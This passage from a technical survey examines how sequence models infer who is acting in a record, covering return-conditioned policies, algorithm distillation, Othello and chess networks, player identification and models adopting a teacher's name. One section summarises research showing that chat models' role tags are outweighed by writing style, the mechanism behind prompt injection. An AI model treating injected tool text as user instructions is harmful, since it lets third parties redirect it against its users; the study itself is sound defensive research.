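P(next situation | past) = P(next situation | past, target)

for the recorded data, so that knowing the target gives no information about how chance events turned out.

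Their remedy, called ESPER, trains a network to sort complete episodes into groups. The training loss favours groupings that help to predict the demonstrator's actions and penalises those that help to predict what happened next in the environment. Each episode is then labelled with the average return of its group. In the gambling task, a group can be all the episodes with the same action, so winning and losing gambles both get the label −2.5. ESPER scored 1.0 on this task. It scored 0.99 in the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that moved partly at random and whose blunders were also luck from the player's point of view. Return conditioning scored 0.80 in the same game, and Conservative Q-Learning scored 0.61.

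Paster and colleagues observe that ESPER's groups of episodes resemble datasets from distinct policies, so ESPER comes close to labelling each episode by the policy that produced it. However, a separate network that processes whole episodes does this labelling, and the policy that acts receives only an average return.

The economics survey describes a 2022 proof that return conditioning finds the best policy only under stronger assumptions than value-based methods need, including that the environment is almost deterministic. Like ESPER, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recorded episodes, but it does so for games against an adversary.

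Russo asks what conditioning on success does achieve if it doesn't find the best policy. When each episode simply succeeds or fails, the conditioned policy is

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q is the demonstrators' success rate after action a, and V is their success rate from s overall. Russo proves that this policy never succeeds less often than the demonstrators did. It may hardly improve on them, though. If two slot-machine arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the demonstrators pull them equally often, the conditioned policy pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time. This closes 1% of the gap to always pulling it.

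The guarantee fails when "success" means exceeding a high score. Russo simulates 100 arms, of which one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold helps at first, because the reliable arm exceeds it more often than the others do. Beyond a certain point, the policy favours arms that occasionally give extreme rewards, and it becomes worse than the demonstrators' policy.

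The three-action gamble shows the same pattern if the other gamble wins 5 or loses 15 with equal probability. The demonstrators then average −2.17. Requesting a return of 1 raises the model's average to −0.17, but requesting 5 makes it choose that gamble every time and average −5. A return-conditioned model can therefore follow a better or worse policy than its demonstrators, depending on the return requested.

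### Acting as if a weaker player will finish

In Russo's formula, Q is the success rate when the demonstrators finish the episode. When the model is used, it takes the remaining actions itself, and it may choose them much better than the demonstrators did. But it chooses its present action as if a typical demonstrator would take the later ones. Douglas and colleagues call this error predictor-policy incoherence.

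Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A sequence that starts with a diamond and includes a heart always loses. The demonstrators pick at random, so after an opening diamond they complete the set a quarter of the time. For a model conditioned on winning,

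P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

The model opens with a heart two times out of three. If it opened with a diamond, it would go on to pick two more, because every winning record that starts with a diamond continues that way. The model would therefore win every time with this opening, and gives it a low probability only because the demonstrators followed it up so badly.

The remedy is to let the model play, keep its winning games, retrain on them and repeat. If the model learns each new set of games exactly, the definitions in the paper give these results:

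| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrators | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

An opening diamond wins twice as often as a heart once the model plays the later rounds, so each retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy in any finite game of fixed length with a single win-or-lose reward, as long as the initial policy gives every action some probability. Convergence can be very slow. On Russo's two slot-machine arms, each retraining would multiply the odds of choosing the better arm by only 1.02, so it would take about 230 retrainings for the probability of choosing that arm to reach 99%.

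A value-based method could learn from the original random games to open with a diamond, because it calculates each action's Q-value assuming the best available later picks. Chance also causes more of the error than the paper's presentation suggests. In a game without chance, any sequence of actions that once produced the requested result will produce it again. If an opening heart always scored half a point instead of winning half the time, a request for one point would select only the all-diamond games, and the conditioned model would play perfectly without retraining.

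Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a small transformer that they had trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning and had it play against random moves, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Its score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games and to 0.83 after two. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the retraining games.

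The measure of incoherence, the divergence between the model's conditioned and unconditioned policies, did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not refute the theory, which predicts a fall only in the long run. But the better scores alone can't show that the model had become more coherent, since extra training on mostly good games could also have produced them.

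The paper's other experiment is the lock-opening game used to test self-delusion. The padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. Ten positions are the same in every game and five vary. The experts in the recordings know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and the lock opens. A transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed positions but has to guess the other five. After flipping some of those five switches, it predicts success as if an expert had flipped them.

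The delusion measure before retraining, 1.39, is what a model would get if it were certain of an event with a true probability of one in four. Retraining removed most of this error in the model's predictions about its own actions, but raised its success rate only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network trained on random play alone succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all of the model's ability came from the experts.

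Douglas and colleagues suggest that both effects help explain why language models become better agents when trained further on their own outputs, but they did not test this on language models.

### Continuing the record of a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrators that improve during the recording, unlike those described so far. They are reinforcement learning algorithms, recorded as they progress from almost random to near-expert play. A transformer reads several consecutive episodes of such a history, including the rewards but no requested return, and predicts the learner's next action. The learner keeps improving, so the best prediction comes from a slightly better policy than the one that produced those episodes.

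After training, the network's weights stay fixed and its own episodes fill its context. In one task, Dark Room, the player searches a 9 × 9 grid for an invisible goal that stays in the same place across episodes. The network's returns rose over successive episodes to nearly the best possible. A network trained in the same way on expert episodes failed to explore and improve in most tasks. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes, which fits the idea that the network needs to process earlier attempts to improve on them.

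Laskin and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an operator that improves policies. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler explanation. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and one successful episode reveals which applies. A network could do well by returning to wherever an earlier episode earned a reward, and otherwise wandering like a beginner. The post explains the failure of expert training in the same way. Experts always reach the goal, so their records never show a player changing course after an unrewarded episode. The post's author would accept Laskin and colleagues' conclusion given stronger evidence, such as a network trained on Dark Room learning a task with keys and boxes.

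Some of the original results narrow this objection but don't answer it. In a bandit task, the odd-numbered arms usually gave the most reward during training and the even-numbered ones during testing, and the network still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. It can't just have memorised good arms, but it could have learned to repeat whatever was rewarded. In another task, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door locations appeared in training, but a player could still do well by remembering the two places where it had been rewarded.

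A commenter on the post asked why the network improved in far fewer steps than the algorithm it was trained to imitate, when a faithful imitation should improve just as slowly. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how they recorded the training data. Many copies of the source algorithm ran in parallel, 100 of them in Dark Room, and the researchers saved each copy's history separately. Each copy benefited from the others' experience, so it improved faster than its own history would explain.

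This set-up also creates a hidden context, because a copy that heads straight for a corner may be acting on what other copies found there. Its path is then evidence about the goal. A network that drifts into the same corner by chance has no such information, but it could mistake its own path for the same kind of evidence. This probably does no lasting harm in Dark Room, because the rewards soon show whether the goal is in that corner.

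*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) directly tested whether a network can carry out a learner's procedure, by training transformers to copy three algorithms whose internal quantities could be calculated exactly at every step. The trained networks matched the algorithms' actions, internal states and updates much more closely than networks with random weights did. The match weakened over longer runs, most of all for Q-learning. Transformers can therefore learn to track a learner's state, although this doesn't establish what the Dark Room network did.

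*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that networks trained to imitate a learning algorithm also tend to reproduce its inefficient behaviour, and proposes adding a learned model of the environment so that they can avoid it by planning. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one group improved on the original method by about 30% by training the transformer to maximise reward as well as to imitate. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that if the task never changes within a training history, a network may learn to keep relying on actions that used to succeed after they stop working.

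The dispute is partly about wording. A network that continues a learner's record while the environment supplies real rewards gets better at the task, however one describes it. The descriptions imply different results on unfamiliar tasks, but the original experiments used new tasks that closely resembled the training ones.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on whose policy the network follows, Laskin and colleagues filled the network's context with episodes from the source algorithm at various stages of learning, then let the network take over. It improved from each starting point until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the episodes were better. The network trained on experts roughly maintained the level of performance in its context. The learning network can thus continue from another agent's attempts much as it does from its own, and it could do so without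 distinguishing between them.

### Looking inside the networks

Few researchers have examined how a Decision Transformer represents the agent it is imitating. *Decision Transformer Interpretability 2.0*, a preliminary report on LessWrong, studies a three-layer model whose training data came from two versions of one agent. The agent sees either a ball or a key at the start of a corridor and has to walk to the matching object at the far end. One version, which produced a third of the 24,000 episodes, used the agent's ordinary action probabilities. The other used much flatter probabilities, so it took unlikely actions far more often.

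When the requested return is 0.9, the model walks to the correct object with high confidence. When it is 0, the model heads for the wrong object and spreads its probability over many actions, including useless ones such as dropping an object it isn't carrying. The report's author interprets this as the requested return giving the model information about which version of the agent to simulate, since the noisier version fails more often. The model also seemed to switch to the noisier version when the author overrode its moves from the keyboard and took it off its usual route.

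These are observations of behaviour. The author also replaced activations from one run with those from another (activation patching) and traced how information about the ball or key reached the point where the model chooses a direction. The author couldn't explain the results of patching the activations related to the requested return. Nobody trained a probe to identify the version of the agent, so the model could be switching in direct response to unusual positions, without estimating who is acting.

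Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, probed for the policy behind an episode in models trained to predict actions without rewards. Their method fits a short code to each episode that must account for how the episode's actions depend on its situations. They compared it with networks that compute a code from past situations and actions. They then used linear probes to try to identify the policy from the code.

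On the smallest set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the probes were 100% accurate for all four main designs. But Kang and Narasimhan warn that policies of different skill often visit different situations in such datasets, so a probe can succeed by recognising the situation. On a set with longer episodes and a harder test, accuracy stayed at 100% for their design and fell to between 50% and 76% for the others, over two training runs. One of the others still had the lowest typical error in predicting actions, so a network can apparently predict what a policy will do without clearly separating it from other policies.

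No published study appears to have probed an offline reinforcement learning network for the identity of its behaviour policy. An experiment could start with four policies that earn the same average return on a robot task but move differently. Equal returns would prevent the requested return from revealing the policy, and starting all four from the same positions would make location less informative. Researchers could train a Decision Transformer, a plain cloning network and a value-based policy on the combined data. All three would need recent history as input, because a network that receives only the current situation has no way to tell who acted before.

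Researchers would then train a linear probe to identify the demonstrator in situations that all four had visited. The probe's accuracy would be informative only if it exceeded that of the same probe trained on a random-weight network and on the raw history. If it did, the researchers could steer the activations towards one demonstrator and check whether the actions shifted towards that demonstrator's habits more than after a random push of equal size. They could also let the trained network act and test whether the probe assigns the resulting episodes to one of the four demonstrators. To test whether the network represents its own output separately from the demonstrators' actions, they would need pairs of histories that end in the same situation and contain equally predictable actions, with one history produced by the network and the other by a demonstrator.

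The value-based network would need a further test, because its training separates π from μ in every situation. Researchers could pick situations where the two policies prefer different actions and train a probe to decode μ's choice from the finished policy network's activity. For comparison, they could train a new network only to copy π's outputs, without the original recordings. If the probe worked equally well on the new network, μ's choice would be easy to compute from the situation. If it worked much better on the original network, and removing the decoded activity changed that network's actions, the original network would have kept a representation of μ and used it to choose actions.

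## Which player, speaker or author a model takes to be acting

Researchers know more about how networks represent the actor when the networks predict board games, human chess or text. These networks reliably track whose turn it is. The evidence that they also represent which individual is acting is more mixed, partly because many experiments give the network the individual's identity instead of testing whether it can infer it.

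### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. In the version that later researchers studied most, the training games consist of legal moves picked at random. The players have no skill level, style or plan, so the only fact about the actor worth representing is whose turn it is.

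Linear probes could not read the board accurately from this network until researchers replaced the colour labels with "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report that a linear probe classifying each square as black, white or empty was right at most 75% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 99.6% with the relative labels. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

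A line of algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc. The colour c of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A linear probe for colour could therefore fail even if the network held both m and t in a simple form. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would score a little under 75%, since the board is about half full on average. A non-linear probe can multiply m and t, and it reached 98.7% on colours.

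Relative labels suit the game because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, not their colour. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" therefore needs only one procedure for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, which bring information from earlier moves to the current one, fit this scheme. Some heads picked out only the moves of the player about to move and others only the opponent's, so each head switched between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves as the game went on.

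They edited this code to test whether the network uses it. In each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc and pushed the activations at every layer towards the opposite label, as if the disc belonged to the other player. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc, by pushing towards "empty", reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

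Being able to decode the board from a network does not show that the network uses it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could read the board from a single-layer Othello network that did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer network did use it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven different language models trained on Othello, which makes it unlikely that they are a quirk of one design. Even the original Othello network does not always rely on the complete board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computes them in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable.

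A disc's label changes at every move, even if its colour stays the same. Suppose Black takes a corner, where the disc can never be flipped. That disc is "yours" when the network predicts White's reply, "mine" when it predicts Black's next move, and so on until the game ends. If the network is playing White, it still processes the positions where Black is to move, and in those positions the discs it placed itself are "yours". The labels would alternate in the same way if the network were playing neither side.

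Karvonen's chess networks give similar results on real human games. The best linear probe identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, against 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the larger network's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. But Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would have worked whether the network coded pieces by colour or by whose turn it was. Testing the White probes on Black's turns would show which code the network uses.

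### Speakers in a chat

A chat model reads a whole conversation as one sequence, in which special tags mark each part as the developer's instructions (the system role), the user's messages, the output of tools such as a web search, the model's private reasoning or its replies. Turn order cannot identify the source of each part, because a single turn may contain several kinds of text. Style could partly identify it, since users tend to ask for things and reasoning tends to read like someone working through a problem. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might therefore detect either the tag or the style.

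In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in all five tags in turn, then trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could succeed only by detecting the tag's effect on the activations.

The researchers applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it processed a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that the reasoning passages were reasoning, and 3% that the user's messages were. When they removed all the tags, the average for the reasoning passages was 83%. When they put user tags around the entire conversation, it was 85%, and the probe assigned only a 2% probability that those passages were the user's.

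The result held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues placed the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four models. The probes still assigned these messages a probability of 76% to 88% for the user role and at most 20% for the tool role. A plain sentence stating who wrote a passage could also shift these probabilities, as could the passage's position. The probability for the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the input, and adding system tags later in the input made no difference.

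Ye and colleagues conclude that these models do not represent being tagged as reasoning separately from sounding like reasoning. Their experiments show only that style produces much the same activity as the tags do, and outweighs them when the two conflict. Style did not vary with the tag in the probe's training data, so nothing in training kept the probe from using a direction that also responds to style. The model could also represent the tag along another direction that the probe did not need. Training a probe on text in which every style appears under every tag would test this, because the probe could succeed only by finding activity that the tag produces and style does not.

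This is to be expected, because tags and style nearly always agree in the training data, so a model loses little by treating them as one signal. For the reasoning role, the probe responds to text that reads like reasoning, whoever wrote it. A high reading could be mistaken for the model recognising its own thoughts, because in normal use only the model writes in that role.

### Telling chess players apart

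White and the user are roles that anyone can fill. Researchers who study individuals have mostly used online chess, where thousands of people have each left records of many thousands of games. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player as a probability distribution over games, and argues that under certain mathematical conditions two players with different distributions can always be told apart in principle. By this definition, a network that imitated someone perfectly would be the same player as that person.

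McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network specifically to recognise individual players. It converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training moves lists from the same player closer together and lists from different players further apart. To identify a player, the researchers averaged the lists from 100 games and found the known player with the closest average. The network picked the right player from 2,844 candidates 98% of the time.

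Much of that success comes from openings, which many players memorise and repeat. A simple comparison of the first five moves was right 93% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the moves from the fifteenth onwards. The network was still right 86% of the time, while a comparison of five moves fell to 24%. The network did equally well on people whose games it had not seen in training. It also identified 93% of players when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900, so it was not only measuring strength. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and to 31% for top-ranked players, who were much stronger than anyone in the training data.

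Even without the opening moves, the network's representation of a player depends on the openings they choose, because these determine what kinds of position arise later. Players with the same favourite first move ended up close together. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two halves were on average as far apart as two different people. The network has learned something that usually identifies a person, but it could misidentify a player who took up a new opening.

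These results show that moves contain enough information to identify a player, but not that a network trained only to predict moves would extract that information.

### Playing as a particular person

An earlier project by the same group comes closer to that question. Maia is a family of networks that predict human chess moves, one for each of nine rating levels. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained copies of Maia further, each on one player's games, producing 400 personal models. The table shows how often each kind of model predicted the player's actual move.

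| Games by the player | Maia version closest in rating | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Training a model on one player's games made its predictions worse when there were too few games, but improved its accuracy by about four or five percentage points when there were enough. That small advantage is enough to identify a player. If someone makes 3,000 moves over 100 games, their own model might predict 55% of them, or about 1,650, while another player's model predicts 50%, or about 1,500. Chance typically shifts either total by fewer than 30. Given 100 games by one player, the most accurate of the 400 models was that player's own 98% of the time. Using only the player's serious mistakes raised this to 99%.

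After about move 15, the same method identified the right player only 55% of the time, while the network trained for recognition reached 95% on the same 400 people. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts correct guesses and ignores the probability each model assigned to the moves it missed. But training to predict moves also rewards a network less for capturing what is distinctive about a person, since most of what helps it predict moves is common to everyone.

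Training a separate network for every player isn't practical for large numbers of people. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained one shared network with a set of small add-on modules and gave each player a "style vector" of 256 numbers that controls how much each module contributes. To identify someone, they fitted a new vector to 100 of the person's games and looked for the closest existing vector. This found the right player 94.4% of the time among 47,864 chess players, and 86.7% of the time among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars. Changing the vector also changes how the network plays. Mixing two players' vectors produces a style between theirs, and the researchers could shift a vector towards a chosen habit.

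*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) measured how much it helps a predictor to know who is playing when the players are strong. It added a vector of 32 numbers per person to a system built on the latest version of Maia, which already takes both players' ratings into account. The vector reduced the prediction loss by only 0.3% to 1.5%, depending on the rating band. Karvonen's networks received no names or ratings, so they could have gained in this way only by first inferring who was playing.

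*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) provides data for estimating how hard that would be. It modelled eight of the world's best players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against people outside the group. In games held back from training, each player's own vector predicted the moves better than any of the other seven. The average advantage in log probability was 0.020 per move. Over a game of 40 moves this adds up to 0.8, which multiplies the odds of the right player against any one of the others by about 2.3. If all eight players were equally likely at the start, the right player would have a probability of roughly one in four by the end of the game. A network that reads one game at a time therefore gets only weak evidence about who is playing, and using that evidence would improve its predictions only slightly.

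Hanna's main test was whether these models would play each other as the real people do. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that the usual measure, how often a model predicts the exact move, ignores the variability of human decisions. Hanna instead compared whole distributions, using 1,609 real games that the models had never seen, all between members of the group. Hanna's measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

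For the choice of opening, the distance fell from 0.555 with generic elite models to 0.437 with personal ones. Perhaps half of this improvement is an effect of sample size, because some pairs had played as few as 25 real games and Hanna's simulations show that small samples inflate the distance less for the personal models. A test with shuffled identities is more convincing. Of the 40,320 ways to assign eight learned players to eight names, the correct one matched the real openings best. The average assignment scored 0.580, which is worse than the generic models' score.

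The same models did not reproduce the real balance of wins, draws and losses any better than generic ones. A different method, which replaced the network's rating input with a vector learned for each player, reproduced results slightly better but did little to improve the match for openings. So a vector can encode a player's opening repertoire without encoding how well they do against particular opponents.

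In all these chess systems, an engineer tells the network whom to imitate by choosing the weights or the vector. Imitating a specified player is a different ability from inferring the individual from the record. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that makes such inferences about simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. From a pedestrian's earlier walks, it estimates what that pedestrian likes and which places the pedestrian believes are open. Replacing the estimated preferences with others shifted the predicted destination accordingly. But the researchers designed the network to keep preferences and beliefs separate, and trained it on the true values of both, which the simulator supplied as labels and which records of human behaviour don't include.

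### A character built up from statements

Language models receive no labels for who produced their training text either, but that text includes many passages in which one person says several revealing things. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how a model's activations change as such statements accumulate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, a list of statements by one fictional character, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". They recorded the activations at that point and compared them with the typical activations for three characters, obtained from other statements.

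The comparison treats the activations h as a mixture:

h ≈ average + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + β₃v₃, with β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 1

Each v is the direction from the overall average to one character's typical activations, and each β is the weight on that character. With no statements, the weights were about one third each. After 128 statements, the weight on the character who had made them was 0.95. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer.

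The weights behave like the probabilities of a Bayesian reasoner who starts with three equally likely candidates and updates with each statement. Nobody can check this exactly in the language models, because the correct probabilities are unknown. Yan and colleagues could check it in small transformers they had trained on invented data, such as rolls of one of three loaded dice, and found that the weights closely followed the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the predictions moved towards what the new weights implied.

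They have not yet run that second test on the characters, so the shift in Llama might accompany its choice of words without causing it. The method also has only three candidates, whose weights must add up to one, so a fourth character who resembled one of them, or a shared topic, might produce a high weight for the wrong person. The result still goes further than the chess vectors in one respect, because the model built the representation while reading, with no change to its parameters and no name attached.

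"Myself" in the prompt refers to whoever made the statements, not to the model, much like "mine" in Othello. All the statements came from a dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would treat its own statements differently.

### Students that take a teacher's name

How a model identifies itself is another sign of whom it takes the speaker to be. In experiments in 2026, researchers fine-tuned open language models on other models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing anything that mentioned a model or its developer. They then asked the fine-tuned models 22 questions about their identity, such as who had made them.

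Before any fine-tuning, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers. The figure was 45.5% after training on answers written by people and 70.5% after training on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Training on answers from some other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5, did little to make OLMo identify as those models.

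The researchers think this happens because the student already associated the style with the name. Text on the web now includes many conversations with chatbots, often with the chatbot's name nearby, and a base model that learns to predict this text can learn which chatbot writes in which style. Fine-tuning then makes the student write like Claude, so when asked its name, it gives the one it associates with that style.

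Several details fit the explanation that the name came from the students' earlier training text. Base models with more recent training data generally showed stronger effects, and Pythia, an old one, showed none. Students tended to name older and better-known models from the teacher's family instead of the actual teacher. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's training text and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, which may be why DeepSeek's answers had so little effect.

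To test the role of style, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting, then trained three post-trained students on the result. In two of them, the effect nearly disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, had increased its rate of claiming to be Claude by 66 percentage points after training on the original answers, and increased it by 28 points after training on the rewritten ones. Style therefore seems to matter most, though the rewriting probably also removed some content, and no well-known assistant writes in that style.

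A follow-up experiment complicates this explanation by using answers that one model wrote in another's style. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to imitate each other, giving them either the name of the model to imitate or three anonymous examples, and trained three students on the results. They also trained a classifier that recognised the three teachers' ordinary writing with 82% accuracy.

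By the classifier's measure, the imitations moved towards the imitated model by an average of 13.7 percentage points, and the students' own writing on unrelated questions moved the same way by 10.6 points. The name the students used did not simply follow this change in style. Their use of the imitated model's name changed by an average of 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and students whose writing moved further were no more likely to change their name. The students still named the model that had written the answers, 17.7 points more often than students trained on human text did.

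Some of the 17.7 points may come from an identity the student already had rather than one it acquired. Training on human answers also made students less likely to give the name they already had, and GPT-OSS, one of the three, comes from OpenAI and already tended to call itself GPT.

It is harder to explain away the fact that the imitated name didn't transfer, but this doesn't rule out a link between style and name. The imitations were only partial. In 35 of 36 cases the classifier still found more of the real writer's style than any other in the student's writing. A student might give the name that fits its style best overall, in which case a partial shift in style wouldn't change the name. The name might also depend on features of the writing that the classifier doesn't detect and that a model can't easily suppress when imitating another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When Gemini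 imitated Claude by name, this student's claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points.

The most defensible reading is that pretraining links names to several properties of text, and that surface style is an important one. For a cleaner test that controls pretraining, researchers could train small models from scratch on text in which invented assistants have known names and styles, then fine-tune the models on one assistant's style without its name.

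A model can take on its teacher's name without taking on all of its teacher's behaviour. After training on Claude's answers, one large Qwen model called itself Claude 40% of the time. But when researchers asked it about politically sensitive subjects in China, on which Claude and Qwen tend to answer differently, it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to one question. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five of its answers.

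## How models infer skill from a record, including from their own mistakes

A few chess moves can be strong evidence of how well someone plays, though a whole game is only weak evidence of who they are. There are good signs that a network trained to predict human moves uses earlier moves to estimate the player's skill. Language models also get worse after mistakes in their own earlier turns, but it is much less clear that this happens because they infer low skill from those mistakes.

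### How much one blunder reveals

Suppose half the players in the training data are strong and blunder on 2% of their moves, and the other half are weak and blunder on 10%. A network that knows nothing about a player should give a blunder a probability of 6%. If the player then blunders, Bayes' rule gives

P(weak | blunder) = (½ × 0.10) / (½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.02) = 5/6

and the probability of a blunder on the next move rises to

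5/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.02 = 0.087

A blunder multiplies the odds that the player is weak by five, while a sound move multiplies them by 0.92 (0.90/0.98), so it takes about 19 sound moves to cancel one blunder.

Models learn to make this inference in training because it lowers the loss. For predicting whether a move is a blunder, always giving a 6% chance produces an average loss of 0.227 per move, while knowing the player's strength exactly reduces it to 0.212. The difference is small, but it adds up over every move, and strength also affects which sound moves people choose.

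The same arithmetic applies when the record consists of the network's own moves. If the network treats those moves as evidence about the player, each blunder it makes raises the chance of another. A perfect predictor would still keep the same average standard of play, because its games would have the same statistics as the training games. About half would settle towards a blunder rate of 2% and half towards 10%, so the average would stay at 6% from the first move to the last. The average gets worse only if the network also makes mistakes beyond those implied by its estimate of the player, for instance because it has lost track of a piece. The network then treats each extra mistake as evidence of a weak player, which makes later mistakes more likely.

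In the bandit problem, a model that treated its own choices as evidence made a false inference about the machine. In chess, a game that starts badly and continues badly is a realistic record of a weak player, and it is a failure only because the user wanted good moves.

### A chess network after twenty random moves

In Karvonen's founding experiment on inferred skill, chess networks received no player ratings in training. A linear probe on the 16-layer network distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network had random weights. For the 8-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

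Much of the probe's success therefore does not depend on training, so the evidence for a learned estimate of skill is the improvement over this control. On the bigger network, training cut the probe's error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%. Probes on the random networks became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain. The test also excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, who make up most of those in the data.

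It is also unclear whose skill the probe detects. Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, so the network could be estimating the overall standard of play in the game rather than the skill of the player about to move. Testing the probe on games between badly matched opponents would help distinguish these possibilities.

Karvonen also steered both networks with the skill vector, the average difference in activations between strong and weak games. The table gives their percentage scores against Stockfish over 5,000 games.

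| Network and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Random moves favour neither side on average, so bad positions alone don't explain why the larger network's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that after a random opening the network predicts the moves of weak players, because the record looks like weak play. In line with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The vector also recovered half of the lost score in the larger network and 46% in the smaller one, which is more than it should have if the networks simply played strange positions badly.

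The 99.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe can only output "low" or "high" and was trained on turns 25 to 35 of human games. Hardly anyone plays twenty random moves, and the probe might classify anything unusual as "low". Running the same test on the random-weight network would show how much of the 99.4% comes from surface features of the notation. However, a Bayesian reasoner who considered only strong and weak humans would be just as confident. In the worked example, if White made ten of the random moves and four were blunders, the odds that White is weak would be about 375 to 1.

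The steering result is stronger evidence. It shows that the network could play these positions better than it did, and that how well it plays depends partly on activations that distinguish strong games from weak ones. To test whether the random opening lowers the score by changing these activations, researchers could measure how far the random moves shift them along the skill direction, and whether undoing exactly that shift restores the score. They would also need to measure the effect of pushing the activations equally far in a random direction, which Karvonen's results do not include.

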